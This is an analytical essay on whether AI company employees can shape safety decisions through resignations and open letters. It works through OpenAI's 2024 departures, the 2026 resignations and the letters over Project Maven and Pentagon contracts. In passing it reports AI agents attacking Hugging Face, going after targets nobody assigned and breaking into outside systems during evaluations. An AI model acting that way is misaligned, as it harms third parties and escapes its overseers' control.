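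A collection of visible disputes is therefore a biased sample. Scholars of international relations found the same problem with deterrence. A crisis happens only after deterrence has failed, so someone who studies only crises will miss the cases where it worked. Studying only public disputes at AI companies similarly misses the plans that leadership dropped before a dispute began.

### How much a signal should change an estimate

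Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a belief with new evidence. It combines the *prior*, which is the probability someone gave a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, with how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that staff at a company have strong or weak influence. The company then goes a year without a public dispute. If staff have strong influence, leadership will often anticipate their objections, but sometimes it will misjudge them and provoke a protest. Let the probability of a quiet year in that case be 0.6. If staff have weak influence, the year will be quiet when objectors can't afford to leave and noisy when they can. Let the probability then be 0.5. After the quiet year, the probability of strong influence is:

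(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.55 ≈ 0.55

The observer's estimate has risen from 50% to about 55%. A year with a public dispute would have lowered it to about 44%, so neither result would justify much confidence.

The evidence is weak because the two likelihoods are close, with a ratio of only 1.2. To be informative, a signal must be much likelier under one hypothesis than under the other, but it can be rare under both. Suppose a leaked document shows that leadership approved a release and then cancelled it after staff objected, with no other apparent reason. If the chance of seeing such a leak in a given year is 3% under strong influence and 0.2% under weak influence, the ratio is 15, and seeing one raises the probability of strong influence from 50% to about 94%.

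Five quiet years would raise the estimate to about 71% if the years were independent. But the same executives and pay scheme might explain all five, in which case the later years would add little to the evidence from the first.

The likelihoods are a matter of judgement. Someone who thinks fear keeps most objectors quiet might put the probability of a quiet year under weak influence at 0.8 instead of 0.5. The same quiet year would then lower their probability of strong influence to about 43%. Two people can therefore agree about everything that happened at a company, start from the same prior and still move in opposite directions. To settle their disagreement, they would need to know how often fear stops employees from objecting.

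### Where the model is too simple

**Influence depends on whether staff act together.** The worked example treats the objectors as a single player. In practice, an L of 15 might stand for thirty researchers, each a loss of 0.5 to the company. Leadership would then back down only if it expected more than twenty of them to leave. A researcher might do well by leaving with many colleagues to start a new laboratory but badly by leaving alone, so each would want to know what the others would do. The same thirty people could therefore have strong influence or none, depending on whether someone organised them.

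Their colleagues may also want the release, and leadership might lose them instead if it drops the plan. The example ignores this risk. The mass threat to quit OpenAI in November 2023 was not a call for caution either.

Leadership can also adjust a plan rather than carry it out unchanged or drop it. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats voice as members' capacity to take part in setting policy. This capacity takes resources, but it gives members a share of what the organisation saves by keeping them. Leadership can prevent an exit by adjusting its policy. An AI company might add two weeks of testing and then release the model, and outsiders would see an ordinary release even though employees had changed it.

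A wave of resignations can change who is left to object, since, as Hirschman argued, an organization can lose its most valuable members this way. If everyone with good alternatives has left, the remaining objectors may all have an E of 0, and the following year will be quiet. Calm after a wave of departures is therefore a worse sign for staff influence than calm at a company that has kept its critics.

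Employees can also withdraw without resigning. Clark, Golder and Golder count any withdrawal of loyalty as exit, including working less. A researcher who disagrees with a project might move to another team or put little effort into it, and neither would show up in turnover figures. *Exit, voice and loyalty* (2000), a review of the research that followed Hirschman's book, found the results somewhat disappointing. It argued that his scheme is more complicated than it looks, and that researchers need to separate different aspects of exit and voice before testing how the two are related.

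Some people leave on principle. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* notes that people who leave a group no longer have to be complicit in what it does. Conscience can make a threat to leave more credible. If a researcher will resign over the release of a particular model, and no pay rise could persuade her to stay, leadership has a good reason to reconsider. But a very similar resignation letter might come from a researcher who has decided that nobody should build such systems. She will leave whatever happens to that model, so leadership can't keep her by dropping the release.

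**Leaders may share the concern.** Bachrach and Baratz imagine an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. The man halts, but he is a soldier trained to obey sentries and would have stopped even if the sentry had been unarmed. Executives who cancel a release that staff opposed may also have been worried about it. In the worked example, leadership gains 10 by going ahead. If their own worry reduced that gain below zero, they would drop the plan whatever the objectors intended to do. Preference attainment, which compares what staff asked for with what the company decided, would wrongly count this as a success for staff.

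But employees may have caused the executives' worry through months of argument and test results, in which case they influenced the decision without anyone threatening to leave. The game leaves out this kind of persuasion because it fixes in advance how much leadership values each outcome. This is a serious omission if employees influence decisions mostly through ordinary debate, as OpenAI's leaders suggest.

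## What resignations show, and what they cost the company

Resignations are easier to count than the arguments employees lose, but people leave jobs for many reasons. In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, someone with a good alternative leaves because the other side won't give way. Researchers also leave for more money, a new project or a rest, and their farewell posts may not mention these reasons.

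### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him, resigned in May 2024. After a dispute over computing power, Leike complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products." OpenAI dissolved the team after the two resigned.

More people followed over the summer, including the co-founder John Schulman and the researchers Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) takes its estimate of the total from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April. By his count, about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and about 16 remained. "It's not been like a coordinated thing," he said. He thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products.

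Kokotajlo believed OpenAI was fairly close to building such a system but not ready for it. He said its communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what researchers could publish about the risks. He admitted he couldn't speak for everyone who had left. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its record on safety.

Some of what OpenAI did after Leike left looks like a response. It announced its Safety and Security Committee the same month, and in August it put Zico Kolter on its board. Leadership may have wanted to answer the criticism, but no public document shows that it would have acted differently had Leike stayed. Some of the remaining safety researchers moved to other teams where they could continue similar work.

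### Could this have been ordinary turnover?

Some people will leave any group of 30 in a year. Suppose each of them has a 15% chance of leaving and decides independently of the rest. The expected number of departures is 30 × 0.15 = 4.5. The probability that exactly *k* people leave is

C(30, *k*) × 0.15^*k* × 0.85^(30 − *k*),

where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 30. Adding this up for every *k* from 14 to 30 gives about 0.00004, or roughly one chance in 26,000.

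The 15% is an assumption, so it is worth trying higher rates.

| Yearly turnover | Expected departures out of 30 | Probability of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.5 | 0.00004 |
| 18% | 5.4 | 0.0003 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 0.008 |
| 30% | 9 | 0.04 |

Retention data suggest that the lower rates are more realistic. The *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) by SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles, found that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, the annual departure rates are about 11% at Anthropic, 12% at Google DeepMind, 18% at OpenAI and 20% at Meta. For example, OpenAI's rate is 18% because 0.82 × 0.82 is about 0.67.

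These figures cover whole companies and don't separate out safety staff. They also predate the resignations of 2026 and a great deal of hiring. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the prospectus for the company's initial public offering. Most of them probably haven't been there long enough for a two-year retention rate to mean much.

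Kokotajlo's numbers were estimates, and he was a critic of the company. But even if only ten people had left, the probability of losing at least that many at 15% annual turnover would be about 1%. Journalists also wrote about this group because so many people had left, which creates a selection effect. Yet if they had been watching 100 groups of the same size, the chance that at least one would lose 14 or more people through ordinary turnover would still be only about 0.4%. Kokotajlo was describing about eight months of departures, so using a full year's turnover overstates the probability of losing this many people through ordinary turnover.

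The calculation only rules out 30 people making separate decisions at a normal rate. Something raised the rate or made people leave together, but it need not have been a loss of influence. Rivals may have made better offers, or the closure of Superalignment may have left people without a job they wanted. People may also have copied each other. If each departure makes the next more likely, the decisions aren't separate, and a small initial cause can lead half a team to leave. These causes can also work in sequence. Leike might have left because he lost an argument, and his junior colleagues because their team had closed.

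### Telling the explanations apart

Five kinds of evidence would help. None is decisive alone, but the explanations lead us to expect different things.

| Evidence | Lost influence | Better offers | Reorganisation | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | A decision they opposed | A new role | The end of a team or project | A colleague's exit |
| Timing | Soon after losing an argument | After a rival starts hiring | After the team closes | In clusters after the first exit |
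| Destination | A company they trust more, a campaign, or work outside the industry | A better-paid job | Similar work elsewhere | Often the same place as a colleague |
| Unvested pay | They give it up without compensation | The new employer makes up for it | The company may offer severance | Varies |
| Other teams | Fewer departures than among safety staff | Similar losses among other sought-after staff | Losses mainly in reorganised teams | Losses mainly where people know each other well |

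The public evidence on the 2024 departures is mixed. Leike's stated reason and its timing are consistent with a loss of influence. Schulman wrote in his farewell message that he wanted to concentrate on alignment research and hands-on technical work, and that he was leaving for that reason, not because OpenAI failed to support alignment research. Both men went to Anthropic, which could reflect lost faith in OpenAI or simply an attractive offer.

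Many of the others said little, and non-disparagement agreements gave some of them a reason to keep quiet. Hardly anything is public about how much unvested pay they gave up or whether a new employer replaced it.

By Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI's safety group lost 47% of its members in eight months, while the company-wide rate was 18% a year. A comparison with OpenAI's other research teams would probably help most, but the company-wide rate is the only rough substitute. General competition for AI talent doesn't explain the difference unless rivals especially wanted safety researchers. Anthropic did want them, so better offers may be part of the explanation. Given what Leike and Kokotajlo said, lost influence also seems likely to have been a large part, but nobody can say how many of the 14 departures it explains.

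### Sharma and Hitzig, February 2026

Two resignations in one week of February 2026 show that how much outsiders can learn from a resignation depends heavily on whether the employee names a decision. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* quotes Mrinank Sharma's two-page farewell letter to Anthropic, in which he complained of constantly feeling "pressures to set aside what matters most". He was worried about several connected crises, of which AI was only one, and planned to study poetry. The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* is unkind, though the letter's vagueness is a real problem. Sharma may have lost serious arguments at Anthropic, but his letter doesn't identify one that an outsider could check.

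Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, named the decision she resigned over, the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT, and explained her reasons in the New York Times. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from affecting answers. She predicted that the company would eventually override such promises, and this can be tested against what it does. But the rollout was already under way, so her resignation couldn't serve as a threat to stop it. To count her resignation as a case of lost influence, one would also want to know whether she had argued against advertising inside the company and who had answered her.

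Tech Brew says that week's exits were by people responsible for keeping AI safe who left over ethical concerns, but its own examples only partly support this. Two co-founders of xAI also left that week with friendly farewells, though Elon Musk implied that he had pushed them out. OpenAI had also dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, whose leader, Joshua Achiam, said its work was wrapping up and became chief futurist. Counting all of these as protests would exaggerate the extent of protest, because the week included only two protests, along with two departures with no stated safety motive and a reorganisation.

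### Jacob Coxon, September 2026

Jacob Coxon had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports that he told the Wall Street Journal he had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He announced his resignation on 7 or 8 September (reports differ) and said he was leaving the industry.

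Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, so better pay doesn't explain his departure. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had been there for four months and would have had to stay two more for any shares to vest. He pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he kept some financial interest in the industry's success.

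The sacrifice makes it more likely that he meant what he said. But the best-known resignation of the year tells us much less about employee influence, because Coxon described what he expected to happen and gave no example of leadership overruling its staff. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* makes the similar point that he thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure around it, but did not call it fake.

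### Did Coxon cause the calls for a slowdown?

Amodei's essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", came out on 12 September, four or five days after Coxon's post. Altman and Musk endorsed it the same day. The events leading up to the essay make it unlikely that the resignation moved three chief executives in a week.

- **4 June.** Anthropic published a report on AI systems that help to build their successors, which Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* treated as a major warning.
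- **July.** OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki signed a statement saying that society might need the option to buy time, as Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* (2026) reports.
- **Later in the summer.** OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations after their models had broken into outside systems, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.
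- **6 September.** Pachocki called for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention in a blog post.
- **7 or 8 September.** Coxon resigned.

Pachocki's post came before Coxon's, so it can't have been a reaction to it. Amodei had publicly backed the general idea in July. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) sets out the two reasons his essay gives for his change of mind: AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and the swarm that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets nobody had given it. Ball calls the essay "a real reversal", because Amodei had considered the 2023 letter calling for a pause premature. Amodei wrote that "over the last few months, I have become convinced" that more prudence was necessary (quoted in International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*).

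The essay's omission of Coxon means little, because an executive has reasons not to credit an employee who has just accused him of irresponsibility. When CNN asked about him, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*. He also said Coxon had been criticising the industry as a whole, not Anthropic. That is a generous reading, since Coxon's post said neither company was acting responsibly.

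Coxon probably didn't cause the executives to take the position they did, but he may have affected when Amodei published the essay, how strongly it was worded and how quickly Altman replied. A dated draft could settle some of this. Coxon's influence on the essay was small if a nearly finished version with a planned publication date existed on 6 September, and considerable if Amodei began writing on the 9th.

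Anthropic's call for a slowdown also did not commit it to slowing down alone. The only step it promised to take alone was to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with desks, badges and the freedom to publish unfavourable findings. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that this lets others check what Anthropic does without slowing the company down. The other two steps required agreement among companies and then among governments. Coxon thought that no company could build superhuman AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, so the plan was closer to his view than Infobae suggests. But Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, did not go further than the plan. In thezvi's reading, the company would accept the evaluators but not slow down alone.

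### How economists measure the cost of losing a worker

A resignation gives the remaining staff leverage only if leadership minds losing people. An economist might estimate how much an employer minds by comparing firms' performance before and after someone leaves. This comparison is misleading when the same thing causes both the departure and the firm's later performance. For example, people leave firms that are already in trouble, and those firms may then decline for reasons that have little to do with the departures.

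Simon Jäger and Jörg Heining (2022), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, avoided this problem by studying unexpected deaths. They used German social security records to compare small firms where a worker had died suddenly with similar firms where nobody had. A firm's prospects were unlikely to have caused the death, so later differences between the two groups mostly reflected the loss of the worker.

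The main measure was what happened to the dead worker's colleagues. Their wages rose on average, and they became more likely to stay. A firm that could immediately hire an equally good outsider at the going wage would have had no reason to pay them more. The gains were concentrated among people in the same occupation, who could take over some of the work. When a manager or highly skilled worker died, colleagues in other occupations tended to lose pay, presumably because their own work had depended on that person. Workers were also harder to replace where the job was specialised and few people in the local market could do it.

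Hirschman worried that exit removes the people who would complain most effectively. Jäger and Heining's results suggest that resignations at AI companies can also strengthen the bargaining position of remaining colleagues who do similar work. If three of the five people who can run a certain kind of dangerous-capability test resign, the company needs the other two more. But employees whose work depended on a leader who resigned may lose bargaining power. The Superalignment researchers, whose team OpenAI closed after Leike left, may have been in that position.

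Resignations differ from the worker deaths at German firms in two ways. Someone who resigns can take her knowledge to a competitor or tell the press why she left, so a resignation can hurt a company more than a death would. The German firms also generally still wanted the job done, whereas an AI company that loses a safety researcher may decide that it can manage without the work. She would then have little leverage even if she were very hard to replace, because her leverage depends on how much leadership values her work.

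### What one researcher is worth

Suppose a researcher whose work is worth $20 million a year more than the company pays her resigns. If the company takes six months to replace her, it loses $10 million. If the replacement then produces half that surplus for another six months, it loses $5 million more. With a $5 million signing bonus for the replacement, her resignation would cost the company $20 million.

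Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or about $180 million a day. A one-week release delay that lost 5% of that week's revenue would cost about $64 million. On these assumptions, a company would rather lose three such researchers than wait a week. The figures could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but this may be why one resignation seldom changes a valuable decision unless other losses come with it.

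The cost of losing an employee depends on what she adds that her colleagues or a new hire could not, so average revenue per employee is the wrong measure. Anthropic took in more than $6.6 million per employee over the year to September 2026, but it would have taken in most of that money without any given employee.

Publicity might do the company more harm. Coxon criticised Anthropic while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, when a company has unusual reason to care about its reputation. But any harm is hard to find in its valuation. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors lowered their valuation from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion in the week before the October filing, after Anthropic had disclosed some of its finances. The drop came more than a month after Coxon's post and had an obvious financial explanation. Boston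 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the filing lists failure to keep key staff as a risk to the business. Companies routinely include such warnings, so this one doesn't show that Anthropic was especially worried.

### Competing offers

Offers from rivals make it easier for employees to leave and more expensive for the company to replace them. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had reason to make a competitor's offers sound extravagant, but even a much smaller bonus can compensate a researcher for the unvested shares she gives up by leaving.

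A researcher who joins a rival also hurts her employer more than one who retires, because the rival gets her work. SignalFire found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic's were to move to OpenAI. If a reputation for safety is part of the reason, as it was for Coxon, then employees hurt companies they consider careless by choosing to work elsewhere, which might influence safety decisions even without public protest. But the ratio would also have favored Anthropic if it had been smaller and growing faster, since it would have had more jobs to fill and fewer engineers who could leave.

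High demand for researchers also makes resignations harder to interpret. When each of them has several lucrative offers, more will leave for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Share sales and listings

Employees of a private company can own valuable shares and still have little money to spend. In February 2026 Anthropic was arranging for staff to sell some of their shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Investors were ready to buy as much as $6 billion worth, but staff sold less than that, SightsIn Plus reports. Many evidently preferred to wait, and by October investors were discussing a valuation more than four times as high.

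Such growth makes resigning more expensive. Suppose an employee received shares worth $4 million at the February valuation, vesting evenly over four years. If she resigned after one year, she would forfeit three-quarters of them, worth $3 million when she joined. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the forfeited shares would be worth nearly $13 million, ignoring any dilution from new shares. She would need a much stronger objection to a release to resign over it.

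Vested shares don't tie an employee to her job, but a public warning could reduce their value. Once she can sell them, she has less to fear from leaving or speaking out. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that a listing could allow employees to sell the shares they have earned. They may have to wait, because Anthropic was considering longer-than-usual lockups (periods after a listing when existing shareholders may not sell), according to Newsquawk's *Anthropic considers letting shareholders sell in IPO, reports The Information*. OpenAI's staff will have to wait longer for a listing. Altman said in September that going public in 2026 would be "ill-advised" because of concerns about AI safety.

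Employees who have sold their shares can threaten to leave more credibly, but many will leave because they no longer need a salary. A wave of departures soon after a lockup ends would therefore be poor evidence of a safety dispute, even if some of those leaving cited safety concerns.

Anthropic's plans to go public also include a small formal say for staff. Under its prospectus, non-founder employees hold Class E shares, which carry votes on a narrow set of issues and no right to profits, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. An employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many ordinary shares she has pledged to charity. In thezvi's account, the founders and employees voting together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most ordinary matters. Staff votes could therefore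 matter in a conflict between the founders and the Trust, but employees can't use these shares to stop a release.

### When AI does more of the research

Belfield's argument for employee power depended on the scarcity of AI researchers, and the companies are trying to make AI do more of those researchers' work. In *Anthropic*, a research note for investors, Rolfes (2026) reports that the company merged more than 80% of its production code through Claude and that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code. Code is an imperfect measure of research, since much of it can be routine. But thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

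AI could increase or reduce researchers' leverage, depending on whether it complements or replaces them. Losing an engineer who directs a large amount of automated work may hurt the company more than losing one who writes all her code herself. Delays also do more damage when rivals are improving quickly. If only people can still choose good experiments or notice that a result is wrong, those who do this well could gain leverage even as the company needs fewer programmers.

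Once AI can do these things too, a colleague with a few more agents could take over a departing researcher's work, and the company would lose little. Safety researchers might keep their leverage for longer if leadership, customers or regulators insist on human judgement about whether a model is safe to release. That leverage would last only as long as someone with power over the company wanted an independent judgement.

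Employees can't easily tell when the first situation will change to the second, and leadership has little reason to tell them. A researcher who expects to be replaceable in two years has a reason to use her leverage now, but also a reason to stay quiet until her shares vest, because she may not get another job that pays as well.

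## What open letters and threats to leave show

An AI company seldom changes a valuable decision to keep one researcher, so employees who want more influence write to their leaders together, and occasionally threaten to leave together. Open letters are easier to study than resignations because they contain a dated demand, which outsiders can compare with what the company did next.

### Preference attainment

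Political scientists who study lobbying call this comparison *preference attainment*. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reviews it alongside two other methods. One is to ask lobbyists, officials or experts who has influence, which mostly measures reputation. The other is process tracing, which reconstructs a decision step by step from documents and interviews.

The simplest version of preference attainment places everyone's position on a scale and measures the distance between what a group wanted and what the decision-makers chose. But a short distance may only mean that the two sides agreed from the start. Schneider and Baltz, whose work on 15 European Commission proposals Dür describes, therefore also recorded where the ministry in charge had begun. They calculated

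influence = |G − S| − |G − F|,

where G is the group's ideal, S is the ministry's starting position and F is the final national position. The result is positive if policy moved towards the group. This choice affects who looks powerful. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of lobbying success differ depending on whether researchers take account of the reversion point, which is the policy that would apply if nobody agreed on a new one.

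The formula still counts all movement toward the group's position as the group's influence, whatever caused it. To measure influence, S should be what leadership would have decided without employees' views, with every other pressure still in place. Suppose a company plans one week of testing, staff ask for ten, and the company tests for four. The formula gives |10 − 1| − |10 − 4| = 3 weeks. If a regulator would have made the company test for three weeks anyway, the staff's influence was only |10 − 3| − |10 − 4| = 1 week.

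The correction can also raise the estimate of employees' influence. Suppose the company tests for one week as planned, but would have skipped testing after a rival's launch if staff hadn't objected. Staff preserved a week of testing even though the schedule didn't change. Dür makes the same point about lobbyists who work to hold off an opposing group.

To apply the method to a letter, an outsider records the demand, leadership's position beforehand and the outcome. If leadership moved towards the demand, the outsider credits staff only with the part of that movement that other pressures do not explain. Separating out those pressures is the hardest step. Dür thinks preference attainment tends to overestimate influence, while process tracing tends to underestimate it because a gap in the documents can look like a lack of influence. He recommends combining the two methods where possible.

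### Project Maven and its aftermath

Google's work on Project Maven used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. In April 2018 employees wrote to Sundar Pichai asking him to cancel it and to adopt a policy that Google would never build technology for war. More than 3,000 employees had signed the letter when it became public. Intelligibberish's *Google Hands the Pentagon Its Entire AI Stack for Classified Work* (2026) gives the later total as about 4,000, which was nearly 5% of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees that spring. The signatories included dozens of senior engineers. Signing under their own names inside the company carried some risk, but the letter contained no threat to leave. Several employees resigned anyway, according to Fortune (2026).

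Before the protest, Google had given no public sign that it wanted to end the military contract. In June it announced that it would let the contract expire the following year, and it published principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Both changes brought Google closer to what staff had asked for, but it did not cancel the contract immediately and continued other work with the military.

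Fortune writes that the backlash forced Google to give up the project. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) says only that employees' objections contributed to the decision. This weaker claim is easier to defend, since Google also faced bad press and criticism from academics. But much of that criticism began with the employees' protest, and it is hard to think of another pressure that would have changed Google's mind within two months. Of the letters considered here, this one probably made the most difference to a safety decision.

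The Pentagon continued the work with other contractors. Nolan reports that Amazon and Microsoft took it over, whereas Intelligibberish names Palantir and says the programme has since grown to $13 billion. Google's staff changed what the company did, but they may have had no effect on what the military could do.

Google's policy did not last either. In February 2025, the company removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. The promise had held for more than six years, which is a long time in this industry. A researcher who scored the letter's results in 2019 would have found that staff got most of what they wanted, but after the 2025 change, half of that was gone.

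Employees tried again in April 2026, when about 600 of them, about 0.3% of Alphabet's staff, asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. They sent the letter on Monday 27 April. According to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), Google signed the contract at four o'clock that afternoon. If that is right, leadership had almost certainly decided before reading the final letter, and staff could have influenced the deal only through earlier arguments. The Next Web reports that the contract's guardrails on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are advisory, and that the government can ask Google to adjust the safety settings.

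The same article mentions that Google had quietly dropped out of a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms in February 2026, after an internal ethics review. If employees' objections led to the withdrawal, employees influenced the decision without an open letter. A study of open letters alone would include the defeat in April but miss this possible success two months earlier.

The smaller number of signatures may not fully explain the change since 2018. Comparing that number with Alphabet's whole workforce understates the influence of the 2026 signatories if most of them were AI researchers, whom the company would find harder to replace than the average employee. Google had also just seen the government punish Anthropic for refusing similar terms, so even a letter with as many signatures as the 2018 one might have failed.

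### The threat to leave for Microsoft

The November 2023 letter at OpenAI is the clearest example of a collective threat to leave. Three days after the board dismissed Sam Altman, employees demanded that the directors reinstate him and resign. They said they might otherwise join him at Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed. Many of their names reached the press, including those of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, who as a director had helped to dismiss Altman.

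Within days Altman was chief executive again, and all but one of the directors who had removed him had left the board. Staff therefore got nearly everything they asked for, faster than in any of the other cases, even though the board had already replaced him and so started as far from their demand as it could be.

Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back, so employees weren't solely responsible for his return. But it makes little sense to divide the credit between staff and Microsoft here. Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat to leave believable, and the offer was dangerous to the board because employees were willing to accept it. In terms of the game described by Clark, Golder and Golder, Microsoft had raised the value of leaving for all employees at once, and the board stood to lose the whole company.

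Signatories risked fairly little while Microsoft's offer stood. As the share of employees who had signed approached 100%, refusing to sign would probably have drawn more attention than signing. Some people may have signed for that reason, and outsiders can't tell how many signatories would have gone to Microsoft.

The strongest objection to using this case is that it wasn't about a safety decision. The campaign to restore a chief executive doesn't show that 90% of staff would have signed a letter asking for three more months of testing, or that Microsoft would have offered to hire them if they had.

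Staff indirectly influenced all of OpenAI's later safety decisions, because whoever runs the company makes them. But nobody knows what the replaced directors would have decided, and the staff's influence may well have made OpenAI less cautious. The episode also showed that a board with the formal power to dismiss a chief executive might be unable to use it against the wishes of staff, which could make a future board hesitate to stop a popular release.

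### The letter about the Pentagon's demands

In February 2026 Anthropic was negotiating a contract with the Pentagon and wanted to forbid two uses of its models, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded by signing "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter urging their own leaders to "continue to refuse" permission for both uses. The organisers worked for neither company, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

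Axios (2026) counted more than 160 signatures from Google employees and more than 40 from OpenAI employees on Thursday 26 February. By Saturday there were 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), and by 10 March there were nearly 900 in all. Axios put Alphabet's workforce at nearly 200,000 and OpenAI's at fewer than 10,000, so Saturday's signatories were about 0.3% of Alphabet and 1% of OpenAI. The organisers verified that all signatories worked at the companies but allowed them to sign anonymously, and about half did, which limits what anyone can say about the signatories' seniority. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and more than 30 other employees of the two companies publicly supported Anthropic in a court brief, but they aimed it at the government and asked nothing of their employers.

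OpenAI, by its own account, already agreed with the letter's demand. Altman told staff on Friday that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, although the letter was worded as if leaders were still refusing. If Altman's statement is taken as leadership's position, he and the staff already agreed, so staff could not have moved him closer to their view.

The contract that OpenAI announced the same day makes this less certain. It allowed the Pentagon to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*. OpenAI argued that it could enforce its limits because the models would run only in the cloud, behind safeguards it controlled. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) complained that the public had no proof of the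 protections. The contract is a better measure of leadership's starting position than leadership's statements, because the contract settles what the Pentagon may do.

By this measure, OpenAI changed its position slightly. Axios reported that by Monday Altman had gone back to the Pentagon to change the contract's wording. The original text had covered only "private information", which could have left the military free to buy Americans' location data and browsing records from brokers. The new text also forbade deliberate tracking through bought data. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a further change to the contract to use OpenAI's services. Nobody had formally signed the new language when Axios reported it. The reported changes concerned surveillance, so staff worried about autonomous weapons gained nothing visible from them.

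Employees were only one source of pressure that weekend. Slashdot's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon Deal As Sam Altman Admits It Looks 'Sloppy'* reports that users were urging each other to delete ChatGPT, and Tech Newsday's *OpenAI amends Pentagon deal after backlash over surveillance concerns* (2026) reports that more of them were uninstalling it. Losing customers would worry a company even if its staff were happy. Altman first admitted that he had rushed the announcement in a message to employees, which he later published. This suggests that he cared what they thought, but he might have written it to reassure them about a change he was making for other reasons. The change was modest, and staff deserve at most a small share of the credit for it.

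The change did not satisfy Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI and resigned over the deal. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got". At Google, the April contract was a worse result for the signatories. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026) reports that a spokesperson repeated the company's view that AI should not be used for mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the limits in the contract were only advisory.

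### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research could advance too quickly for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to pace that research. A few days later, the letter had 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026).

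Korbak and colleagues put the number of OpenAI signatories at 394. The best available headcount comes from LinkedIn, where 10,473 people listed OpenAI as their employer on the day of publication, so about 3.8% of the company signed. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces that figure along with early shares for three companies:

- At Anthropic, 546 of 5,567 people had signed, or 9.8%.
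- At OpenAI, 350 of 10,473 had signed, or 3.3%.
- At Google DeepMind, 199 of 10,219 had signed, or 1.9%.

LinkedIn's employee counts are rough. Its July count for Anthropic is higher than the end-of-September count in the company's prospectus, so Anthropic's true share was probably a little above 10%. The Google figure is less reliable because the 199 include people from other parts of the company, such as one who works on security for media customers at Google Cloud. The share would be only 0.1% if all Alphabet employees were counted.

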